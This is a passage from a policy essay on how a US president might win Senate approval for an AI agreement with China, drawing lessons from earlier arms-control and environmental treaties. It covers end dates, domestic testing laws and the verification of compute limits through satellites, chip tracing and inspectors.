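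Each country therefore has less and less time to discover cheating and respond, and must pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth that cost after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth making. These durations depend on assumed numbers, so they are not forecasts. Still, the model shows that a growing stock of chips might reassure senators while making cheating faster. Safety research is a better safeguard in this respect. If both countries did it and could verify each other's work, Gan's agreement would last 25.5 months.

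### Setting an end date

Henry Kissinger opposed the test ban treaty in 1999 partly because it had no end date. Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for allowing larger training runs. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

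Finke would also let a country leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to compete. Builders have completed a large AI data centre in as little as four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider finished its own. If no outsider could plausibly compete, Finke would omit the exit clause.

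Senators should readily accept an end date, and some nuclear arms treaties have had one. But companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend the five years preparing for a burst of training, and lobby against renewal as the date approached. The agreement also lasts less than five years in all three of Gan's versions, so lasting that long would require cheaper monitoring or slower growth in computing power. An exit clause concedes less than it seems to, because presidents also withdraw from treaties that have no end date.

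### Passing domestic rules first

Congress ordered cuts in hydrofluorocarbons before the Senate voted on the Kigali Amendment. Congress could likewise first pass a law requiring AI tests, such as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The president could then negotiate an agreement that extended similar tests to China.

No such law exists yet, but the government has begun to control some models under existing powers. An essay in Persuasion (2026) describes an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of models before release. It also reports that the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, which led the company to disable two of them.

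Chemical producers accepted an ozone treaty partly because they expected American rules anyway. AI companies might accept an agreement for the same reason if a strict law looked likely to pass. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to prepare to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

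A testing law would do little harm to an agreement and might make it more effective. Limits on American training are riskier if China has not accepted the same limits. In Gan's model, some domestic rules reduce the danger from American AI but increase the danger worldwide, because they slow the leader just when the follower can catch up. Training limits would also give China what it wanted without a concession in return. Congress could avoid this by delaying the limits until an agreement took effect, but then senators could not see beforehand how companies coped with them.

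### Bringing senators into the talks

Deibel's main lesson from 1999 is that the more a treaty would mean for the United States, the more the White House needs to involve the opposing party in negotiating it. Clinton found leading Republicans unwilling to help. Deibel thinks Clinton should therefore have lowered the stakes by seeking a ban that was less than total and lasted for a limited time, but admits that such a ban would have been harder to negotiate and worse at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

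For AI, Senate leaders could appoint members of both parties to follow the dialogue with China that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to in September 2026. The group would be useful only if it included senators who might vote no and had a real negotiation to follow. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that the dialogue will involve many agencies with overlapping responsibilities, and that their capacity to manage it may be the more immediate problem.

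Having senators observe the negotiations would weaken an agreement only slightly, but it might not win many votes either. Chuck Hagel led the Senate's observers at Kyoto and still opposed the protocol. Diplomats also value secrecy, because publicity can attract opponents who would lose little if the talks failed.

### Finding someone senators trust

For AI, the trusted endorsers that Kreps and colleagues describe could be the Joint Chiefs, the intelligence agencies or the companies.

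AI companies know most about the technology. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they would prefer slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Their support would help, but a senator could suspect them of wanting rules that held back smaller competitors.

Military leaders would probably be more persuasive to Republicans, and could ask for more in return. The obvious request would be an exemption for military AI, which would badly damage the agreement. One data centre can serve commercial, intelligence and military customers, so inspectors would struggle to tell whether a training run was really military, and either country could use the exemption to hide a forbidden run.

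### What could inspectors detect?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to be the main difficulty in verifying a limit on training. They think governments can monitor known data centres and track new chips.

Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent. Such a site uses around 10 megawatts of power and needs a large cooling plant. Smaller sites are harder to find. The table compares how easily satellites can spot sites of different sizes with how long each site would take to reach two proposed limits, if every chip ran at about half its top speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

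| H100 chips | How visible, without deliberate concealment | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | About a day | About 3 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | 12 days | About 32 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | More than 300 years |

A container of chips could therefore exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft within four months. The highest limit is much easier to verify, since a site too small for satellites to find would need years to reach it. But Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out larger sites if a government deliberately hides them. A site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but it could reach even the highest limit in about four months.

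The number of untraced AI chips is a serious concern. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. With more work, researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

Restrictions on research are harder to check, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers still need computing power to test their ideas, and that few people can advance the field. Inspectors could monitor both the computing power and these researchers, though interviews would become less useful as AI systems did more of the research.

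### Is the technology ready?

Governments could already use the simplest verification methods, such as sending inspectors to declared data centres to count chips and install cameras. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most of the methods they studied needed years of research first. One promising idea is a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what the chip is doing. They thought engineers could design and test a version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

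The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* also concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such verification methods as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". A president who submitted a treaty in 2027 would therefore have to rely heavily on human inspectors.

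Heavy inspection creates another problem, since the information that shows compliance can also reveal secrets. Records of chip use might show how often a company runs experiments, or which sites do military work. Daley expects countries to restrict access for this reason, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents can then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, report that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for biological weapons because it might expose companies' confidential information.

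### Would that satisfy the critics of 1999?

Better verification would partly answer Senator Jon Kyl's objection that other countries could test nuclear weapons secretly. Supporters of an AI agreement could argue, as supporters of the test ban did, that the smallest violations matter least. This argument would be convincing for a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but not for a limit low enough to exceed with a few hundred chips.

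It would not settle the matter, because senators in 1999 also disagreed about how much certainty they needed. Daley warns that opponents could treat every imaginable way to cheat on an AI agreement as proof that nobody could verify the agreement.

Inspectors would also have less time to catch violations of an AI agreement. After a secret nuclear test, a government still has to build and deploy the weapon. A developer can copy and use a model as soon as it is trained, so inspectors would have to catch a forbidden training run while it was under way.

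Daley recommends that experts from both countries test monitoring methods together before their governments take firm positions. Scientists did this for the test ban over two decades, but AI experts would have to move much faster. The test ban work produced much of the monitoring system that works today, though it did not win over the Senate.

### Where the comparison with earlier treaties breaks down

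The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol within three months of receiving it but held the test ban treaty for two years. An AI limit could be out of date after two years. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites one proposal to review limits at least once a year, and researchers who think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. That is far too often for the Senate to vote on each change.

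The government owned the weapons laboratories that the test bans affected, and it could promise them money and work. But private companies own most of the chips and models that an AI agreement would restrict. The chemical industry is a closer comparison, though CFC producers could hope to sell substitutes, while AI developers have no obvious substitute for more capable AI.

The United States might also give up far more than it did in earlier agreements. It had no nuclear tests planned in 1999, and the first ozone cuts were cheap. A strict limit on AI could delay new medicines and economic growth. Supporters would have to weigh these losses against a danger that nobody can measure well. For ozone, Thomas Moore had official projections of skin cancer deaths in 1987. For AI, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, based on a scenario rather than data,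 and also tests the model with 25%.

Most proposed AI agreements would put limits on China, which the Kyoto Protocol did not. That would remove the main objection in the Byrd–Hagel resolution, but it would make China's honesty a central issue, as in the arguments over Soviet cheating in 1963. China would also have to accept the limits, and an equal freeze would preserve the American lead because China's best models are some months behind. Chinese negotiators might ask for chips or shared technology in return, and such a request could lose the president votes in Congress.

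### Is a weak agreement worse than none?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opposes any such agreement, however strong. Dodge and Hochberg share McBride and Thierer's fear that rivals would cheat or catch up, and add that American courts and companies would obey the agreement while the Chinese government secretly ignored it. They also doubt that inspectors could check AI at all, since the same model can draft a legal document or help with a cyberattack. They would rather deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, without asking for its cooperation.

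The history of biological weapons supports part of their argument. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the program. An AI agreement that relied on promises could fail in the same way. It might also make Americans less careful, as the Joint Chiefs feared the test ban would in 1963.

Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence weakens the case for their alternative, though. They describe how smugglers allegedly misled suppliers about where servers with restricted chips were going, and how Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. If export controls are this easy to get around, the United States cannot count on them to keep China behind. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is also much weaker against a small agreement that limits nothing. If China failed to declare a training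 run, American developers would lose little, because they could have kept working.

Some people who want strict limits worry that weak measures would do too little. The Persuasion essay says voluntary reviews and export controls fall far short of what superintelligence requires. It does not call them harmful, but politicians could use them as an excuse to do nothing more. A strict agreement, however, would require the Senate to accept much more. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the institute recognises a right to attack facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. Senators might see that as a commitment to risk war.

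Supporters of a small start think it would make a stronger agreement possible later. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic but vital. The Institute for Progress wants the US and Chinese governments to use their dialogue to write guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify a future agreement. Even Scher and colleagues list preparatory steps governments could take immediately.

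The ozone agreements are the best precedent for starting with a small agreement and strengthening it later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research but required no cuts in emissions, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. The 1963 test ban is less encouraging because Kennedy's promise to continue underground tests made a full ban harder to reach. A small AI agreement is more likely to lead to a stronger one if the president wins votes for it without promising to protect the training runs that a later agreement would need to limit.
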